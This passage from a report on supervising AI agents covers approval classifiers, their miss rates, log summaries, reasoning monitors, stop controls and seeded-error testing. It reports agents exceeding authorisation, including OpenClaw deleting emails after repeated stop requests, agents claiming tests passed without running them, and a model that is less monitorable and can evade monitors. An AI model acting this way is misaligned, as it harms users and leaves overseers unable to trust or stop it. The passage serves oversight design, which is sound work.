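Judging first takes longer because the reviewer has to do part of the agent's work. That is practical for a refund decision but not for a 600-line code change, where the reviewer could instead note which files the change should affect. People may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. If every claim requires a prior judgement, reviewers may start entering "pay" automatically, so the method is better reserved for high-stakes decisions and a small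 random sample of the others.

### Reviewer rotation

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of the agents' requests. A new reviewer hasn't yet learned to expect good work from the agents, but also doesn't know the project and may miss a fault that the regular reviewer would recognise. Each handover also takes time.

The work reviewers do between turns probably affects how closely they check. Among people in the study who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Moving someone from one agent's queue to another's may therefore do little to restore their scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues propose having people alternate between doing the same work with and without AI assistance, which would also help them keep the skills they need to recognise a mistake.

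Yu and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive alternative, in which someone else inspects a reviewer's work after a long run of approvals. The run length that triggers an inspection needs to be chosen carefully, because long runs are normal when the agent makes few mistakes. If one request in a hundred is faulty, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of correctly approving the next 100 in a row. Setting the threshold at 300 would reduce that chance to about 5%, but a careless reviewer could then approve 300 requests before anyone checked.

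## Automatic filters and summaries before human review

An automatic filter can handle routine requests and send only the doubtful ones to human reviewers, who then see fewer of the prompts that people tend to approve without reading. But the reviewers never see the harmful actions that the filter wrongly allows. A summary of a long log has a similar drawback, because reviewers who read only the summary don't see what it leaves out.

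### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts. The tool gained an automatic filter, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, the date of Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its incident log, begins with a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project).

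The agent first lists the branches, which the fixed rules allow because actions that only read or search can't change anything. The rules also allow edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review and undo those later. The agent then tries to delete branches from the copy of the project that it shares with other people. No rule allows that, so the command goes to the classifier.

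In the first stage, the classifier is instructed to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. Most commands pass and run immediately. If the classifier flags the deletion, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. It should block the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

A blocked action normally goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms alone should rarely trigger this. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 of them would take about 5,000 safe actions, and three in a row would be very unlikely unless the classifier was consistently wrong about something in the project. Originally, Claude Code ended the run if no person was available. According to Anthropic's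 documentation page *Permission modes*, the agent now continues without the blocked action. This lets long jobs continue, but an agent that keeps trying similar actions gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also read this material. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

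### What the published figures show

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. It also generated 1,000 attempts to leak private data.

| | Sound actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Simulated leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
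| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release them but cannot catch any that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

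The 17% miss rate is based on only nine missed actions out of 52. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so the filter might miss anywhere from 80 to 300 of 1,000 similar actions. That interval accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were selected. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

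Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, larger test in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary approval prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The sampling error on the classifier's rate is about two percentage points. Its 11% miss rate doesn't replace the earlier 17%, because these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action may be wrong only because it isn't what the user meant. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

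The same test suggests that people are poor at catching what a filter misses. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier's performance also changes between versions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

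### When flagged actions go to a person

Suppose an organisation sends every flagged action to a reviewer instead of back to the agent, and 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the published rates, the two stages flag about 41 or 42 of the harmful actions and miss the other eight or nine. They also flag 40 harmless actions. The table compares this with using the fast filter alone, and with a stream in which harmful actions are a tenth as common, assuming each review takes 30 seconds.

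| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Filter | Harmful ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fast filter alone | 46.7 | 846 | 5.2% | 7.4 hours |
| 50 | Both stages | 41.5 | 40 | 51% | 41 minutes |
| 5 | Fast filter alone | 4.7 | 850 | 0.5% | 7.1 hours |
| 5 | Both stages | 4.2 | 40 | 9.4% | 22 minutes |

When harm is ten times rarer, the two-stage filter is no worse, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from about half to less than one in ten. A reviewer who sees nearly ten false flags for every correct one may start to dismiss them all.

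The fast filter alone flags five more of the 50 harmful actions than both stages together, but a reviewer might not catch any more of them. Based on the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment, a reviewer would miss about 20% of the harmful actions in the long queue and 7% in the short one. The reviewer would therefore catch about 37 with the fast filter alone and 39 with both stages. In this example, the second stage saves almost seven hours of reviewing without letting more harmful actions through.

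Nobody reviews the eight or nine harmful actions that the filter misses, so the organisation would learn about them only through random checks of unflagged actions or after they cause damage. If the true miss rate is 30%, the filter misses 15.

A filter can also leave the cases it is unsure about to the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) describes a filter, built from the choices of 205 people, that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. It matched users' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it decided only the cases it was most confident about. However, a filter that copies a user's decisions will also copy careless ones.

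### Commands whose effects are hidden

A filter that reads only a command may not be able to determine what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard instruction to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. A file in the project defines what the command deletes, which might be a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. Anthropic's classifier can take account of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because writing it was one of the agent's actions. It can't do the same for a script that was already in the project.

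The researchers' alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated workspace and records what changes. An AI approver reads a short report of the effects and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper also blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

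The researchers built these tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work. On 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results do not measure the version Anthropic's customers use.

A trial run is possible only if the system can undo it. Caper cannot recall a message or a payment, so it blocks network access and reports any attempted connection.

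### What summaries of long logs leave out

Anthropic warns that when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it can remove a message in which the user set a boundary, such as "don't push". Auto mode's classifier then has no record of the boundary, so a user who needs a firm limit has to enter it as a fixed rule.

People who return to an agent after an hour often start with its summary of its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions.

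Many of these omissions are harmless, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened. The study doesn't show how often summaries left out actions that mattered, such as forced deletions. A less complete summary was only a weak warning sign, since summaries omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

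Summaries can also lose the order of events. "Fixed the bug and ran the tests" could describe an agent that tested its final code or one that made another edit after the test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more the sequence in their summaries resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern comes from how the score is defined, because if an agent carries out its whole plan in order, anything in the summary that matches the plan also matches the log, and the score cannot favour the plan. The result is a good reason to take the order of events from the log, but it is weak evidence of how often summaries get the order wrong.

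A second model may not help check the summary if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The researchers asked a model whether the log supported each of 99 claims. The model accepted 66, but the researchers accepted only 36 when they read the logs themselves. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from an agent that had never run a test. The checking model came from the same family as most of the agents, which may have made it lenient, but the researchers didn't run their planned comparison with an unrelated model.

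A summary is safer when it starts from records that the agent did not write. The consequence statements in the consent ledger and Caper's report both do this. In one case, software reduced a 165-kilobyte record of a command's activity to 3.4 kilobytes, keeping file changes, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys. The report also counts the events it leaves out, so the reader knows it is partial. For summaries that agents write, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome, such as passing tests, that no action in the log could have verified.

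### Clearer displays and false confidence

A better display can save time without helping people catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a long log of steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

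The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

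For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log for four answers and the new display for the other four. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
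| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants identified wrong answers about 15% faster with the new display, but their detection rate was the same 54%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary log. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display. The samples are small. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for time includes it.

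The new display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A designer could instead leave each requirement unticked until the reviewer has opened the evidence for it.

Other studies are more encouraging. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that people answered questions about ten recorded coding sessions faster and more accurately with a visual display than with the standard log. In a test with eight participants, *AgentGUI* (2026) found no evidence of a trade-off between speed and accuracy. But participants in both studies had to find out what an agent had done or where it had gone wrong, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin's had to decide whether anything was wrong. A display may make a log easier to search without making an unsuspected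 error easier to recognise. The higher confidence that *DiLLS* (2026) reports for its layered summaries of agents' logs is therefore a benefit only if accuracy improves too.

### Written reasoning as a stream to monitor

A model's written reasoning can reveal why an agent does something. If an agent deletes a failing test, the command may look like routine cleanup, but a note that "the build will pass without this test" would reveal that the agent deleted it to make the build pass. Monitoring the reasoning therefore complements a filter like Anthropic's, which can block a harmful command even when the reasoning looks innocent.

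The reasoning is too long for people to read in full, so automatic monitors have to do most of the reading. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools. Yet in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so monitors have less to find. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

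Lower monitorability makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But if, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, the same flag counts would mean Astra misbehaved only about a quarter less often. OpenAI's other tests also indicate that Astra behaves better than Sol.

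Users may also see only a shortened version of the reasoning. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was summarized. Future models may reveal even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fears that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until models' reasoning is completely opaque. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

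Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to stop an agent's action, but passing a reasoning monitor is only a weak reason to approve it. Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong and the monitor catches 60% of those. A payment that passes still has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong, which is far above the 0.006% threshold worked out earlier for £5,000 payments, so a person should check a payment of that size.

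## Interrupting a stream that is already running

An automatic filter lets most of an agent's actions run without human approval, so a person can control them only by stopping the agent partway through. This is supervision by exception, where silence counts as consent and the system continues unless someone stops it.

Silence is even weaker evidence of approval than a reflexive click. The user may have watched every action and been satisfied, or may have been away from the screen. A log should therefore record "no objection within 60 seconds" and never "approved". Supervision by exception suits work that someone can easily undo, but a large payment still needs explicit confirmation.

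### How much happens before the agent stops

To interrupt an agent, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and make the agent stop. The agent usually keeps working during these steps. Its exposure, the number of actions it takes after the first wrong one, is its action rate multiplied by the total delay. The table shows a hypothetical agent that takes two actions a second.

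| Part of the delay | Time | Further actions | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 12 s | 24 | An audible alert |
| Understanding | 10 s | 20 | The user's limits displayed beside the latest changes |
| Deciding | 3 s | 6 | A rule agreed beforehand, such as "if in doubt, pause" |
| Stopping | 5 s | 10 | A stop control within reach |
| Total | 30 s | 60 | |

Many agents are slower than this. The 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's internal platform together made over 370 decisions a second, or about one per agent every 80 seconds, so a 30-second delay in interrupting one agent would often do no harm. But if a fault affected all of them, they would make about 11,000 decisions in those 30 seconds. Richard and colleagues add that when agents delegate work to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. The rate should also count effects instead of commands,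 since a single command can delete a thousand files.

The harm those 60 actions do depends on whether anyone can reverse them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, 60 actions have a 38% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The estimate comes from an AI classifier. Irreversible actions also probably cluster in certain jobs, so the chance would be much higher for an agent that sends emails.

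### A stop request that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was sorting old email with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting the inbox anyway. She twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it kept going.

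"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). She had to run to the computer and shut down the processes by hand. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it followed her instruction to check with her, and then used it on a much larger one. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which suggests that the agent lost her instruction when it condensed a long history. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code.

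Yue knew what was wrong and what she wanted done about it, so faster noticing or clearer displays would not have helped much. The problem was the delay between her asking the agent to stop and it stopping. Her stop requests were messages that could work only if the agent read them and complied, while shutting down the processes didn't depend on the agent. A stop control should likewise act on the harness or on the agent's access to the account, and it should work from wherever the user is likely to be. It also has to cancel actions the agent has already queued, or a bulk deletion may continue after the agent has stopped.

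### People who take over from automation

Research on pilots, drivers and control-room operators suggests that the earlier parts of the delay grow when a person has only been watching. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an early kind of decision software, which then failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the software was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

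*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes similar laboratory findings, including Wickens and Kessel's finding that people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Slides from NASA distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to understand it. An alarm can make people notice a problem without helping them understand it.

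Endsley later argued in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) that better automation makes this worse, because the more reliable a system is, the less likely its operator is to know what is going on when it fails. One response is to leave the person some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. With an AI agent, the user might choose which suppliers to contact while the agent drafts the messages.

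Automated driving provides the most measurements of takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that had a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

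| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| High urgency, such as a collision within 8 seconds | 2.25 s |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No device in the driver's hands | 2.54 s |
| Device in the driver's hands | 3.61 s |

These averages come from different experiments, so other differences may explain part of each gap. Comparisons within the same experiment are more reliable. In those, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, and drivers were a second quicker the second time they had to take over. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although few studies tested this. They also took longer when they were given more time to take over. The slowest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

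Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) point this out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and add that participants knew they were in an experiment. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers needing far longer than average.

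### Why a log takes longer than a road

A designer shouldn't assume that a person can stop an agent in 2.72 seconds. In most of the driving experiments, an alert meant that drivers didn't have to notice the problem themselves, and a takeover counted as complete when they first touched the controls, whether or not their response was right. Drivers also see the hazard in front of them and have practised braking for years. Someone reading a log at the average speed Brysbaert reports gets through about 11 words in 2.72 seconds, barely enough for one command.

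Two experiments from earlier sections give more realistic times. The table applies them to an agent that takes two actions a second.

| Task | Time | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a car | 2.72 s | 5 |
| Judging one request with the consent ledger | 33.2 s | 66 |
| Identifying a browsing agent's wrong answer with the improved display | 230 s | 460 |

Participants in the last two experiments judged a paused request or a finished answer, with nothing running in the meantime. A moving log might rush their decision or make the error harder to find. They also knew their job was to look for problems, so their times include no delay before they started looking.

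The driving results are a better guide to which conditions matter than to how many seconds a person needs. A user who is typing a message when an agent fails is in a similar position to a driver holding a phone. Sound is probably worth adding to urgent alerts, and a rehearsal is worth the few minutes it takes, especially if the user presses the real stop control.

### Interruptions by experienced users

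Anthropic's study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Yet experienced users also let it run without approval more often. Among people with 750 sessions, over 40% of sessions had no manual approval, roughly twice the share among new users.

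The interruption rate nearly doubles as users gain experience, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. But even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in 11, and The Decoder notes that they don't intervene much more often than less experienced users.

The reasons for interrupting tell against treating the rise as a gain in safety. An AI classifier sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

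| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| Supplying missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the first two groups could include many caught errors, and both also include other things. If corrections made up 32% of interruptions for both new and experienced users, they would rise from 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced users. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input.

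The change in settings alone would increase interruptions somewhat. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. With the prompts off, the user can object only by interrupting. The published figures don't include how often new users refused an action, so total objections per turn could have risen, fallen or stayed level.

Timing also makes interruption difficult. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user with a 30-second delay could interrupt it only if the error came in the first 15 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

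The evidence therefore shows a different style of supervision, but not whether it is better. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can intervene when it matters, rather than require a person to approve every action. That standard is sensible, but a user meets it only if the delay in interrupting the agent is short enough given the agent's speed and the harm it could do.

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. When an agent asks, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first, but the agent asks only when the model recognises its own uncertainty, and OpenClaw started deleting without asking Yue anything.

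### Three ways to buy time

If people can't respond faster, a designer can hold each action before releasing it, slow the agent down, or make its actions reversible. The table compares these options for the agent with 60 further actions.

| Method | Harm after a 30-second delay | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold each action for 60 seconds | None released | Every action takes effect a minute late | Does nothing if nobody is watching |
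| Slow the agent to one action every five seconds | 6 further actions | An hour's work takes ten hours | One action may be harmful enough |
| Keep actions reversible | 60 further actions, all repairable | Storage, and the work of repair | Some effects leave the system |

A hold should be much longer than the watcher's typical response time. Suppose response times have a median of 30 seconds and a long tail of slow ones (a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1). A 30-second hold would stop only half of the errors the watcher eventually notices. A hold of one minute would stop 76%, two minutes 92%, and five minutes 99%.

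A hold can be too long. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over driving better when they have more time than they need, but do worse when the time is unnecessarily long, partly because they can mistake an early request for a false alarm. People who monitor agents might similarly put off reviewing an action that won't take effect for an hour. Holds also work badly when the agent needs the result of one action to choose the next, so they suit outgoing emails and scheduled payments better than commands in a debugging session.

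Unlike a hold, slowing the agent limits the damage even when nobody is watching. An email agent restricted to 50 deletions an hour could delete at most 200 messages during a four-hour meeting. Limiting only the riskiest kind of action delays the work far less than slowing everything, since the agent can still read and draft at full speed.

Rollback, which restores a system to an earlier saved state, gives people the most time, often days. It also discards any good work the agent or anyone else has done since then, so an organisation may need to repair individual changes instead. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a sent message can remain public even after rollback restores a code repository. Of the 63 documents they examined, only two clearly showed how anyone would recover from a wrong action. The saved copies also have to be out of the agent's reach. If OpenClaw had only been able to move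 messages into a folder that it couldn't empty, Yue would have had to do little more than sort them after it failed to stop.

Different methods suit different actions within the same job. An agent that manages a mailbox could edit labels freely, move unwanted mail to a protected folder at a limited rate, and hold outgoing replies for five minutes.

### Live speech

Speech can't be rolled back, and slowing it down soon annoys listeners, so a holding delay is the main option. How disruptive the delay is depends on whether anyone has to answer. An audience watching an interpreted lecture ten seconds late loses little, though the words no longer match the speaker's gestures. In a conversation, the same delay comes before every reply, so an exchange of 40 remarks would take almost seven minutes longer, and people would start talking over one another.

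Even a ten-second delay leaves little time to judge a translation. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes about five seconds to say, and a bilingual monitor may need to hear the last word to know whether the meaning is right. That leaves about five seconds to compare the sentence with the original, decide, and cut the sound. The monitor must also hear the translation before the audience does, or the delay gives no protection.

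Correcting an error after it has been spoken is a poor substitute for catching it beforehand. If a translated announcement sends passengers to platform 9 instead of platform 5, a correction 20 seconds later misses everyone who has already walked away. Those still listening have to work out which statement to believe and may miss the next sentence. Captions are easier to repair because the system can replace the wrong number on the screen, although a passenger who has stopped looking will miss that too. The system could hold sentences containing the few details that people act on at once, such as platforms, doses and addresses, until the human monitor confirms them, and let the rest of the speech through with a shorter delay.

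## Testing whether human checking works

A delay or a stop control helps only if someone notices the error, so an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Reviewers' own reports that they check carefully are not enough evidence, and neither are logs of them opening files and running tests, because a reviewer can do all of this and still miss the error.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the error).

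### An experiment with silent defects

Thirty-six people with at least basic skill in Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could hand in the work only after it passed automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

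The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and was explained in a comment. In the last two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

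Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Their confidence did little to indicate which ones they had missed. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5 across the six tasks, while the number of participants who resolved the defect ranged from one to nine out of 12.

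Visible activity was no better as a guide, because participants nearly always did some extra checking.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence showed | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence. The largest drop came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on screen but did not recognise it. A manager who counted extra checks would have rated 65 of the 71 cases as diligent.

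Time was a better predictor. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They probably spent some of the extra minutes fixing the defect after finding it, so a minimum reviewing time would not necessarily improve detection. Skill also helped, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

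People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with their usual ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Eye movements did not reliably indicate success, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

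A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These figures come from only 12 and six people, respectively. If those six had resolved one more defect, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be about one in seven on a standard test. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after the visible failure (39% and 40%).

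The results improved more clearly after feedback. Once participants had seen how their first three solutions did in a fuller test, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They recognised the defect more often, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Such suspicion is useful in a reviewer but may not last after the experiment.

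The 39% figure is not an estimate for working developers. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than in ordinary work, and rarer errors are usually harder to catch. On the other hand, one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Seeded errors, step by step

The same method works outside the laboratory. A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places in the review queue to measure whether reviewers catch it. For an agent's actions, the procedure could have five steps:

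1. Take a sound action from the log, change one detail, such as the account number on a payment, and insert it into the queue at a random time.
2. Keep reviewers blind. They may know that the queue contains seeded errors, but the altered action must have the same layout, timing and supporting evidence as a real one.
3. Score the response. The system records whether the reviewer refused the action and whether they gave the right reason. It also scores some actions that experts have confirmed as sound, to measure the false alarm rate.
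4. Tell the reviewer immediately whether they caught the error, and show them what it was.
5. Remove the error before release. The harness refuses to carry out the seeded action, whatever the reviewer decided.

The last step needs the most care, because a mistake there would send a real payment to the wrong account. The harness should block the altered action before it enters the queue, instead of relying on someone to retrieve it later. If the altered action replaced one that was still waiting for review, the original must also go back to the reviewer, who may have stopped looking after finding the planted fault. The agent should never see the altered action in its history, or it may act on an event that didn't happen.

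### What airports have learned

Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principles of this kind of test to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Its best-established use today is threat-image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports do this for about 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the officer must inspect the bag again without the added image.

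Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied four years of this data from a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. It covered about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 officers. They first asked how many projected threats it takes to tell a good officer from a poor one. Reliability here means the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If one set of threats gives a reliability of *r*, a set *k* times as large should give

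*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, closely matched the airport's data. The table shows the average number of threats each officer had to see. The last column applies those numbers to a reviewer of AI actions who spends 30 seconds on each unit, when one unit in 50 is seeded.

| Reliability | Projected threats per officer | Reviewing time to see as many seeded errors |
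|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 52 hours |
| 0.8 | 214 | 89 hours |
| 0.9 | 481 | 200 hours |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Most organisations would therefore need weeks of data before judging one reviewer. Estimating a team's overall detection rate takes less data. If a large team catches 76 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 67% to 83%.

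Officers' scores on projected threats predicted how well they detected real ones. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and officers caught 79% of the items. When an officer's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching the item were almost 50% higher. But officers caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that an officer will catch 90% of real threats. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or for following one team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

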